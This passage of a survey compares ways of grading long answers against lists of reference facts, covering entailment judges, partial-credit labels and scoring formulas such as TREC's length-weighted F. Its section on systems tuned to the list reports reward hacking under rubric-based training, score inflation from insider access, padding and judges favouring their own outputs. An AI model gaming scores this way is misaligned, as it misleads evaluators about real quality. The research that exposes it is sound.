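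They acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting documents distort the list. AutoNuggetizer has the same weakness because it selects passages for relevance and does not separately check whether their statements are true. FactRBench does check them, but its search results can also be wrong. For example, published counts of the Titanic's dead differ, and a program that finds two of them may keep either or both.

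### Letting a model write the reference

Having a language model write the reference is the cheapest option. In 2024 Jeong and colleagues assembled MedLFQA, a set of 4,948 medical questions from four existing collections. Two of the collections, with 766 questions between them, came with experts' answers, which GPT-4 split into essential and optional statements. A third, K-QA, supplied 201 questions with the lists its doctors had checked. The other 3,981 questions, about 80% of the total, had no answers, so GPT-4 wrote the answers and split them.

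The comparison with K-QA's physicians was the main check on this method. The three doctors compared the answers on nine criteria and found that GPT-4's had fewer important omissions, better reasoning, less irrelevant content and a lower likelihood of harm.

Jeong and colleagues report agreement of 98% or 99% on every criterion, but they counted the doctors as agreeing whenever at least two of the three made the same choice. With only two options, this always happens. With a third option, such as a tie, doctors who chose at random would meet this standard 78% of the time. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how consistent the doctors were.

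The check also covered only K-QA questions, and the doctors did not review GPT-4's answers to the 3,981 questions that lacked a reference. An answer that is better overall can still contain a false statement.

Jeong and colleagues did not check the new lists either. They reasoned that because K-QA's doctors had changed only 6.86% of GPT-4's statements, statements split from accurate answers should be accurate too. But GPT-4's answers in the largest collection yielded only 4.9 statements each, compared with 7.9 for the physicians' answers in K-QA, even though GPT-4's answers were about a third longer. GPT-4 may have put more into each statement, left more out, or written wordier answers.

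### When related models write, answer and judge

Current models would probably write more accurate references than GPT-4, but those references could still favor answers from the same model or related ones. In Pradeep and colleagues' worked example about the triangular trade, GPT-4o wrote the answer, the fact list and the verdicts. A model that puts a fact on a list is likely to put the same fact in its answer. Related models may also share mistakes. If one wrongly lists Boston as the Titanic's destination, another may repeat the error and earn credit for it, while an answer that correctly says New York contradicts the list.

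A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge one another's outputs. They began with criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the output was their own.

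On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with general rubrics, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B by about 11. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. These figures use a majority vote of five models as the standard, because no correct verdicts existed. In the tests with checkable criteria, a vote of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

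These were rubrics rather than fact lists, and on HealthBench the bias was weaker for criteria about accuracy than for those about communication or emergency referrals. Judges may be even less biased when they are given a correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family when grading answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges had the exam board's official answer for most of these questions.

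Lin then removed parts of the grading material for 12 questions. When Lin removed the detailed criteria, the judges agreed as closely as before. When Lin also removed the official answer, a measure of their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The study used judges from only two model families and no human graders, so a small bias remains possible. The results suggest that a correct reference helps judges agree and keeps them from scoring too generously. Lin's references came from people with no connection to the models under test.

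*Beyond Relevance* (2026) defends model judges on similar grounds. It accepts some circularity as unavoidable when human annotation is too expensive, but argues that the risk is smaller if human assessors supply the facts. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a comparison in which human assessors wrote all the lists, while a model judged the longest reports and people judged most of the shorter ones.

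### Systems tuned to the list

Having people write the reference facts gives less protection if a system can predict them. Some systems now draft their own list of facts before they write. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes Crucible, which turns retrieved documents into questions with short answers and uses these to guide its report. This can improve the report, but it also makes the system's method similar to the grader's.

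In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) used Crucible to measure how much a system could gain from access to the list. They chose 19 report requests for which assessors had written the facts without help from a language model. When Crucible worked from the assessors' list instead of its own, its completeness score rose by 44% to 59%. When it also had the judge's instructions, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on completeness and three other measures.

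This is an upper limit, since few systems would predict a whole list exactly. The reports may not have improved much either. The researchers read two reports on one topic, one written with inside knowledge, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts.

Crucible guessed at least one of the assessors' questions without inside knowledge, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a model drafts the list and people then edit it, because another model can produce a similar draft. They did not measure this, since their experiment used only human-written lists.

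They also describe an earlier test of UMBRELA, the tool that picks passages for AutoNuggetizer. Its rankings of search systems had agreed closely with human rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.89). When the systems used UMBRELA to reorder their results, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Human assessors found that the reordering improved the results, but UMBRELA could no longer rank the best systems reliably.

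Developers can also train a model on checklist scores. Jeong and colleagues trained BioMistral, a small medical model, partly on how well its answers matched the lists in MedLFQA. They then tested it on K-QA's lists, which GPT-4 had drafted and doctors had checked. A score that rewards listed facts and penalises contradictions rose from 38.2 to 86.5, on a scale from -100 to 100. Without the fact lists in training, the score stayed near 33. The test questions were new to the model, so it had not simply memorised the lists. But training and testing used the same automatic scoring, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that suit that scoring.

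Experiments with general rubrics suggest that this danger is real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three leading models compared medical answers from a model before and after such training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal for clinical consultations, where the trained model wrote four times as much as before. But for dialogue and creative writing, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model. The gains in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also remained when two judges scored the answers without the rubric. So training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, but a higher score on that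 rubric is weak evidence that they have improved. All these judges were language models, and human readers might have judged the answers differently.

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems to a platform that keeps the test material hidden. But outsiders can't check a hidden list of reference facts for errors or omissions.

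## Deciding whether an answer states a fact

To grade an answer with a finished checklist, a judge receives the question, the answer and one or more items, and returns a verdict on each item. In the program by Pradeep and colleagues, for example, a language model gets a search query, an answer and up to ten items at a time. It labels an item "support" if the answer captures it fully, "partial_support" if the answer captures part of it, and "not_support" otherwise. The model is told to return the labels without explanation. The instructions don't define full or partial capture any further, so the model has to decide for itself whether, for instance, "over a thousand deaths" captures "about 1,500 deaths".

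### Entailment and contradiction

Most judges look for entailment. A statement entails an item if the item must be true whenever the statement is true. It contradicts the item if the two can't both be true, and many statements do neither. The table shows how four statements relate to the item "About 1,500 people died on the Titanic".

| Statement in the answer | Relation to the item |
|---|---|
| "The sinking of the Titanic killed 1,517 people aboard." | entails it |
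| "About 150 people died on the Titanic." | contradicts it |
| "More than 1,000 people died on the Titanic." | neither |
| "The Titanic had too few lifeboats." | neither |

The answer must entail the item, not just share its topic, so it may be more specific than the item but not vaguer. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of the item that Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*. The statements that Nolan is a filmmaker and that he directed *Tenet* are both true and closely related, but neither entails the item.

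These relations correspond to three of the four verdicts: "stated" for entailment, "contradicted" for contradiction and "not stated" for neither. The fourth, "partly stated", has no counterpart. It applies when an answer entails only part of an item, such as the date of the sinking but not the hour.

### Small entailment models and prompted language models

Either a small entailment model or a prompted language model can make the comparison. An entailment model classifies the relation between two texts. Its developers train it on pairs of texts for this one task, so it takes little compute to run but can't follow instructions about special cases. A prompted language model can follow such instructions and also consider the question, but it takes more compute.

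Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested both kinds on answers with known degrees of factual error. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with paragraph-length reference answers, and produced five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase. A language model then altered the facts in four steps, keeping the earlier errors each time. In an answer about American independence, the first step moved the adoption of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The second changed the year to 1781, and by the last step Spain had replaced Britain as the colonial ruler.

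Scores should fall with each step of added damage, giving a Kendall's tau of -1 between damage and score. Six language models each gave the whole answer a single score against the reference. Other methods split both texts into claims and compared the claims, using either GPT-4o-mini or a small entailment model.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| One mark for the whole answer, weakest judge | Prometheus 2 7B | -0.70 |
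| One mark for the whole answer, strongest judge | Llama 3.3 70B | -0.86 |
| Claim by claim, language model only | GPT-4o-mini | -0.95 |
| Claim by claim, with entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B splits the text | -0.94 |
| Claim by claim, with entailment model | Gemma 3 12B splits the text | -0.96 |

The fairest comparison is between the two results for Llama 3.3 70B. The model tracked the damage better when it only split the text into claims and a small entailment model compared them than when it marked the whole answer. The entailment model also did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, so splitting the text into claims seems to have mattered more than the kind of program that compared them.

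The experiments date from 2025 and used judges with at most 70 billion parameters, so current models might do better at marking whole answers. The test also suits methods that count claims, because each step of damage changed a few facts. The steps were not perfectly even. Gharsallah and colleagues found that some changes left the main point of an answer intact, while others made the answer contradict itself.

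This test did not check whether padding a text raises its score from a small entailment model. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" did raise these scores, while prompted language models were less affected. Training a system on an entailment model's verdicts could therefore reward padding.

Developers can also train a small language model to copy a large one's judgments. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge fact items. Training raised its average F1 on a validation set from 0.58 to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a model with 235 billion parameters. But a larger model supplied the reference labels, so these scores measure how closely the small model agrees with that model, not how often it is right.

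### One item at a time or several

A judge that handles one item per request can't confuse it with another, but longer lists need more requests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three language models judge about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Most of the criteria came from general rubrics. Judging criteria separately cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, far less than the increase in requests would suggest. The main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared errors were the same either way.

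The benefit of separate requests probably depends on how much the judge has to keep apart, which may explain why this result differs from the earlier work cited by Han and Kim, in which separate requests tended to improve agreement with people. Checking one answer against ten items is a modest task. Matching a long list of reference facts to a long list of facts from the answer is much harder, and judges often fail at it. In *ListQA*, a test of questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 elements, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) report that a judge shown a whole list tends to accept all of it if most elements look plausible. They therefore pair each element of the answer with its closest counterpart in the reference and judge each pair separately.

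A long answer can also be split into paragraphs. Ma and colleagues check each paragraph against a batch of items and keep the most favourable verdict on each item. This works if one paragraph contains the whole fact, but it may fail if, for example, the first paragraph names a ship and the third gives the date "it" sank.

### Two labels or three

A third label for partial matches lets the judge mark an answer as partly correct when it has the right day but the wrong hour. It also adds a boundary that judges and people can disagree about. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which uses general rubrics for research reports, found that F1 between judges and people, averaged over the labels, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing reports any better. But if the labels were equally common, random guessing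 would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop in F1 could come from having an extra label.

With only two labels, judges must choose one for each partial match, and people and models can differ widely in how they choose. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts marked as not satisfied, but on only 22% to 49% of those they marked as satisfied. The paper suggests that the models interpreted partial fulfilment more strictly than the experts did. The items came from general rubrics, whose criteria are often broader than a single fact.

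Whether to include a partial label matters less when items are short. Ma and colleagues dropped the label for questions whose answer was a single name, because partial matches were rare. With longer items, a partial label keeps information that the scoring formula can later use or ignore.

### Whether the judge sees the question

Some answers make sense only with the question. "About 1,500" fully answers "How many people died on the Titanic?", but on its own it doesn't entail that anyone died on the Titanic. Pradeep and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran all show their judges the question. A small entailment model is given only the texts it compares, so someone first has to rewrite the reply as a full statement.

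Under the rules in ListQA, an answer can also leave out any part of the reference that the question doesn't ask for. If the question is which city OpenAI has its headquarters in and the reference is "San Francisco, California", the answer "San Francisco" is correct. This rule is sensible for short questions, but it gives the judge little help with a broad question such as "What happened to the Titanic?". The question doesn't settle whether the answer must include the hour of the sinking, so the checklist item has to specify this.

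### LongRecall step by step

LongRecall, the program by Ardestani and colleagues, splits matching into stages so that the judge only ever compares a few statements:

1. It splits the answer into facts at roughly the same level of detail as the reference, and replaces pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it looks for answer facts with similar wording.
3. A language model checks whether any of these candidates, alone or together, entail the reference fact. If so, the program counts the fact as covered and stops.
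4. If not, it looks for candidates with similar meaning and repeats the check.
5. If this also fails, it counts the fact as not covered.

The comparison of wording in the second step uses a version of Jaccard similarity, the number of words two statements share divided by the number of different words in both:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

LongRecall's version also tolerates small differences in spelling. Suppose the reference fact is "The Titanic sank early on 15 April" and the candidate is "The liner went down early on 15 April". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct words, a similarity of 0.50. The candidate would pass, because LongRecall's threshold is between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on the dataset. "The Titanic sailed on 10 April" would also pass, with 0.44, so an entailment check has to follow. "The liner was lost before dawn on the fifteenth" would fail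 with 0.15, although it means nearly the same as the reference.

The comparison of meaning is meant to catch such paraphrases. A separate model turns each statement into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the program keeps the closest statements. This method has the opposite weakness. It may pair the Nobel Prize in Literature with the Nobel Peace Prize, and the entailment check again has to reject the match.

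To find a standard for testing LongRecall, Ardestani and colleagues themselves labelled 80 pairs of facts each from QAMPARI, which has lists drawn from Wikipedia, and ExpertQA, which has paragraphs on specialist subjects. They compared their majority verdicts with those of three language models. Llama 3.3 70B came closest, with a kappa of 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA. Its verdicts became the standard for the larger tests, so the human labels support LongRecall only indirectly.

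The table gives F1 against that standard on 900 cases. RoMQA is another set of questions with list answers. "Single prompt" means a model received all the facts from both texts at once.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

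With the same Gemini model, LongRecall did better than the single prompt on every dataset. Because the single prompt also contained the reference facts, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact from the answer. This explains part of LongRecall's advantage, and a better prompt might have avoided some of these errors. On ExpertQA, where self-matching was less of a problem, the gain was much smaller, from 0.42 to 0.53.

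Ardestani and colleagues then examined 50 difficult cases from each dataset. The narrowing stages lost a valid match in only 2% to 4% of them. Most errors came from the entailment check, so the choice of judge affected the results more than the narrowing did. Gemini accepted a false match in 28% of the cases from each dataset, for instance when an answer lacked a required year. Qwen did so in 6% to 14% but rejected more valid paraphrases.

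### Hard cases

The instructions in ListQA, which build on those of an earlier test called SimpleQA, require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", then "124k" and "115k" are correct, but "113k" is not. "More than 50k" is also incorrect, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Whether an answer passes therefore depends on how precisely the item is worded. An answer of 1,517 deaths is correct if the item gives about 1,500, but an answer of about 1,500 is incorrect if the item gives 1,517.

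Not all the examples in the instructions follow the rule. In another example, the reference height is 1.73 metres, and "1.75" counts as correct because the question already specifies metres. This example is meant to show that an answer can leave out the unit, but the last digit is wrong. A judge that learns from the examples could reasonably conclude that small errors are acceptable.

A strict entailment judge would reject a hedged statement such as "The Titanic may have sunk on 15 April", because it doesn't entail that the ship sank on that date. ListQA accepts hedges and guesses as long as the answer includes the fact and nothing in it contradicts that fact. This lenient rule suits a test of what a model knows. In medical advice, it would treat "may need treatment" and "needs treatment" as equivalent, although they can lead to different decisions.

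The problem also arises when the item is hedged. If a physician wrote that two drugs may raise the risk of a dangerous reaction, an answer claiming that they always cause the reaction entails the item, so a judge that tests only for entailment would give the exaggerated answer credit.

An answer can imply a fact without stating it. For example, it might say that the Titanic's lifeboats could hold 1,178 people and that about 2,200 were aboard. The checklist item that the lifeboats had room for about half of those aboard follows from these numbers, but the reader has to do the division. Other inferences need outside knowledge. In one case from LongRecall, the reference stated that certain workers might be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status. The answer stated only that the Labour Relations Act applies to legal employment. The language models accepted this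 as the same principle, but the human annotators wanted the link stated explicitly.

More often, the models were stricter than the people. The people accepted a correct description of the town of Pittston that left out its county, and an answer on professional ethics that covered one of two required points. The models rejected both. Ardestani and colleagues think that the models followed the instructions more literally, while people drew on context. Neither approach is always better. The models were right to reject the Pittston answer if the checklist treats the county as essential.

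An answer may state a fact and later contradict it, for example by saying first that about 1,500 people died and then that 150 did. LongRecall stops as soon as it finds a statement that entails the item, so it would count the fact as covered. The method of Ma and colleagues would too, because it keeps the most favourable verdict from any paragraph. A judge that reads the whole answer can detect the contradiction, but it needs a rule for how to score the item.

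Always letting a contradiction override a match would penalise some good answers that mention a false claim in order to correct it. For example, an answer might say that early newspapers reported everyone aboard the Titanic saved, but that about 1,500 people died. A judge would have to recognise which claim the answer endorses, which it can't do by checking the sentences separately.

### Checking single verdicts against people

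The largest of these checks on single verdicts comes from ListQA. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran took three models' answers to about 200 questions, and human graders marked each of 3,313 list elements as correct or incorrect. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same verdict on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.793. Most elements were wrong, so two graders marking elements at random, in the same proportions of correct and incorrect, would agree about 65% of the time. The judge was slightly stricter than the human graders and gave each of the three models a slightly lower score.

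This test was fairly easy. The elements were mostly short names, dates and titles, and a simple word-overlap rule agreed with people on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.735. The judge's agreement with people could be lower on longer factual statements. The human graders also used the same criteria as the judge, so the result shows that the judge applies those criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria are right.

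Results on other material vary. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a smaller model from the same family agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items, with a kappa of 0.76. Those items came from rubrics for reasoning, not fact lists. RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch included, is much closer to a fact checklist than their other material because each criterion is whether an answer contains a particular point. On RiceChem, the three language models matched the teaching assistants' verdicts 76.1% to 79.2% of the time.

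They also tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Their verdicts matched the teaching assistants' 81.0% and 80.3% of the time, respectively. Across all their tests, the language models cost at least 16 times as much as either of them. A cheap judge can be as accurate as an expensive one, but on this material every judge disagreed with the human label about one time in five. Some of those labels may have been wrong.

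### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Running the same judge again shows whether its verdicts are stable. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) sampled pairs of answers and criteria from medical and scientific rubrics and collected three independent verdicts on each pair. Any two verdicts on the same pair agreed 94.6% to 95.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and kappa was between 0.86 and 0.88. Agreement was lower, at 86.0% to 90.5%, on criteria that some answers met and others didn't. Those criteria separate good answers from bad ones, so the overall figures somewhat overstate how consistently the judge tells them apart.

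Repeating a verdict reveals random errors but not systematic ones, because a judge that always overlooks a missing year will make the same mistake each time. Over five passes through RiceChem, only about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed, but 19% differed from the teaching assistants'. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case, in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

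Asking a different judge helps less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, from sets where people had rated texts on a scale. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The human raters had disagreed about some of these texts, so the judges may not always have been wrong, but the pattern also appeared where the raters were unanimous. Han and Kim likewise found that clarifying general rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. When Rao and Callison-Burch pooled several judges' verdicts, the result was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

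## Turning verdicts into scores for completeness and accuracy

Once every item has a verdict, a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Different formulas can rank two answers in opposite orders, even when applied to the same verdicts.

### Scores for completeness

The simplest score is recall over all items. If a checklist has $n$ items and an answer states $E$ of them, the score is

$$\text{recall over all items} = \frac{E}{n}$$

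Every fact counts the same, so an answer that omits the main event can make up for it with a minor detail. Recall over essential items prevents this by leaving the optional items out of both counts:

$$\text{recall over essential items} = \frac{E_{\text{essential}}}{n_{\text{essential}}}$$

The comprehensiveness score that Manes and colleagues use for K-QA excludes optional statements, which make up about 44% of the total. A short answer that covers the essentials can therefore get full marks.

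Under TREC's scoring, an answer that states every optional fact but no essential one scores zero, the same as an empty answer. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004) objected to this in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* because a reader might still find the optional facts useful. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) report that the median score on many questions in earlier TREC comparisons was zero. They explain that systems struggle to score above zero when a list has few essential items.

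Partly stated items require another choice. A strict score gives them nothing, while a lenient score gives half credit. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compute both versions over all items, over essential items, and over a weighted mix in which an optional item counts half as much as an essential one:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in V} v_i + 0.5\sum_{i \in O} v_i}{|V| + 0.5\,|O|}$$

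Here $V$ is the set of essential items, $O$ the set of optional items, and $v_i$ the credit for item *i*. The main measure is the strict score over essential items. The later paper by Pradeep and colleagues uses only strict scores.

Their worked example, GPT-4o's answer about African rulers and the triangular trade, shows how far the six scores can differ. Against an automatic list of 15 items, GPT-4o marked 6 as stated, 7 as partly stated and 2 as not stated. Against an edited list of 18 items, a NIST assessor marked 5 as stated and 13 as not stated. The formulas then give these scores:

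| Score | Automatic list, model's verdicts | Edited list, assessor's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All items, half credit | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| All items, strict | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Essential items, half credit | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Essential items, strict | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Weighted, half credit | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Weighted, strict | 0.42 | 0.25 |

With the automatic list, half credit for partly stated items adds about 0.2 to each score. It makes no difference with the edited list, because the assessor marked nothing as partly stated. With that list, the choice of items matters more, since the answer states only one of the six essential items.

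Half credit also narrows the gap between human and model judges. On 36 edited lists, assessors marked 35.6% of items as stated and 6.6% as partly stated. On the same lists, GPT-4o marked 27.2% as stated and 18.7% as partly stated. A strict score over all these verdicts is 8.4 points lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but with half credit the difference is about 2 points. This is an average, so the two judges may still disagree about individual answers. Half credit also rewards vagueness, because an answer that partly states every item scores 50%.

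### Scores that penalise contradictions

K-QA's hallucination rate counts the essential and optional statements that an answer contradicts. The formula doesn't divide this count by the length of the list, so a longer list gives an answer more statements to contradict. The published figures amount to contradictions per 100 answers. The lowest, 15.4, corresponds to about 31 contradictions in 201 answers.

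That result came from GPT-3.5 with three worked examples and retrieved medical documents, a setup that covered 62.9% of the essential statements. GPT-4 with only the worked examples covered the most, 67.7%, but had 25.4 contradictions per 100 answers. Choosing between them requires deciding how much a contradiction matters.

A combined score makes that decision in advance. If an answer contradicts $C$ items, the score is

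$$\text{combined score} = \frac{E - \lambda C}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a contradiction. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives entailment minus contradiction, the kind of score that Jeong and colleagues used to train their medical model.

The penalty determines when guessing pays. Suppose a model could add a claim that has probability $p$ of matching an item and otherwise contradicts it. On average, the claim earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points, which is positive only if

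$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model never loses points by guessing. With a penalty of 1, guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. A medical checklist might justify the higher penalty.

### The Titanic answers under each rule

Answer A states items 1 to 3 of the Titanic checklist and omits the lifeboats and the shipyard. Answer B states every item except the third, which it contradicts by giving 150 deaths. If items 1 to 3 are essential, the scores are as follows:

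| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall over all items | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| Recall over essential items (K-QA's comprehensiveness) | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| Essential items count 1, optional items 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| Weights of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| Entailment minus contradiction | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| Number of contradicted items | 0 | 1 | A |

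The scoring rule alone can therefore decide the ranking. With weights of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, Answer B loses three points for the death toll, and Answer A also loses three, for the lifeboats and the shipyard together. In the combined score, Answer B ranks higher if the penalty is below 1, and Answer A does if it is above 1. Researchers should fix the rule before they see the verdicts, because afterwards they could choose one that favors a particular answer.

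Only the last two rules treat Answer B's false death toll as worse than an omission. Neither answer has a partly stated item, so strict and half-credit scores are the same. If Answer A also said that the ship had too few lifeboats, a judge might mark item 4 as partly stated. Half credit would then raise Answer A's recall over all items from 0.60 to 0.70, while strict scoring would leave it unchanged.

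### Empty answers and very long ones

An empty answer gets a perfect score on K-QA's contradiction count. Subtracting contradictions from entailed items gives it zero, which is still better than the score of an answer with more contradictions than entailed items. A very long answer, by contrast, can score well on completeness by including everything.

TREC's remedy in 2003 was to combine recall with a limit on length. Each answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every item it matches. If it matches $r$ essential and $a$ optional items and is $l$ characters long, the allowance and the length-based "precision" are

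$$\alpha = 100\,(r + a), \qquad P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l \le \alpha \\ \alpha / l & \text{if } l > \alpha \end{cases}$$

The final score combines $P$ with $R$, the recall over essential items:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

An optional item therefore earns no recall but lets the answer be 100 characters longer without a penalty.

The number $\beta$ sets how much recall matters compared with length. Hildebrandt and colleagues give it as 5 for the 2003 track, and Harman's *A Tale of Two Evaluations* also describes recall as weighted five times. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives $\beta$ as 3 for the following year, with the allowance still at 100 characters. Because the formula squares $\beta$, recall has 25 times the weight of precision in the average when $\beta$ is 5 and 9 times when it is 3.

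Voorhees called the $\beta$ value of 5 arbitrary, and it turned out to penalize long answers too little. One team at TREC 2003 submitted a simple baseline that returned up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the subject of the question, with some repeats removed. Hildebrandt and colleagues report that it scored 0.493, compared with a median of 0.192, and that only the same team's other systems beat it. The best of those scored 0.555 with answers averaging 2,059 characters, while Hildebrandt and colleagues' system scored 0.309 with 620 characters. When they recalculated the scores with $\beta$ at 1, their system almost tied with the top system and clearly beat the baseline.

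The Titanic answers show the same effect. Suppose someone pads Answer A to 3,000 characters without adding any listed facts, while Answer B stays within its allowance of 400 characters. Answer A then has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, while Answer B has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1.

| Value of β | Answer A, padded to 3,000 characters | Answer B, within its allowance |
|---|---|---|
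| 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

In Voorhees's trial with eight systems, lowering $\beta$ moved a system with answers of about 165 characters from fourth place to first, and moved one that averaged about 1,240 characters from sixth to last. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that no value of $\beta$ is correct for every purpose, because a student writing a term paper wants more detail than someone reading on a handheld device.

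More recent comparisons often limit answer length directly, as the 2024 TREC track did with a cap of 400 words. Longer answers still tended to score higher, but Pradeep and colleagues found large differences between answers of the same length. They suggest comparing each system's score with the best score any system achieves with answers of that length.

### Measuring accuracy beyond the list

A limit on length doesn't reveal false claims outside the checklist. To catch these, a grader has to check the answer's own claims against a trusted source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, call the resulting score factual precision:

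$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The test used biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators corrected a model's list of claims and marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Checking one biography cost about $4. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. These figures count irrelevant claims as unsupported, so both errors and off-topic claims lower the score.

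The measure treats every claim as equally important and assumes that the source settles whether each claim is true. Min and colleagues chose biographies because biographies mostly consist of specific facts that Wikipedia covers. Even so, some claims in a sample of PerplexityAI's errors were counted as errors because Wikipedia did not mention them, and those claims may still have been true.

Automatic versions make the method cheaper, but their scores depend on the models that split and check the claims. Lage and Ostermann compare three automatic versions on the same biographies. GPT-4 scores 73.1%, 59.9% and 50.1% under the three versions, but the ten models tested rank in almost the same order each time. The method is therefore better for comparing models within one set-up than for estimating what share of a model's claims are true.

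Current studies usually report precision and some form of recall, but they define them differently. Jafari and colleagues measure precision by checking claims against retrieved documents. They measure recall against a separate list of reference facts, with and without weighting the facts by importance. They also report F1 and the ratio of claims to reference facts, which shows whether a model gets high recall by writing more. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact, and its recall was only 1.8 points lower while its precision was 10 points higher.

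*FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting factual errors, uses no list of reference facts. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims and defines recall as

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{\text{supported claims}}{K},\, 1\right)$$

This measures how many true claims an answer contains, not whether they are the claims it should contain. If the target is five claims, an answer consisting of five true claims about the Titanic's furniture would get full marks for both precision and recall.

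*ManuRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions about manufacturing, uses a reference answer for both measures. GPT-4 splits the answer and the reference into claims, and any claim in the answer but not in the reference counts as an error. CLEAR also compares the two texts in both directions, but heading by heading. The table compares the two ways of measuring precision on the Titanic answers. Each checklist item counts as one claim, and the outside source is assumed to give the ship's destination.

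| Answer | Recall | Precision, outside source | F1, outside source | Precision, reference only | F1, reference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A plus "bound for New York" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A plus "bound for Boston" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

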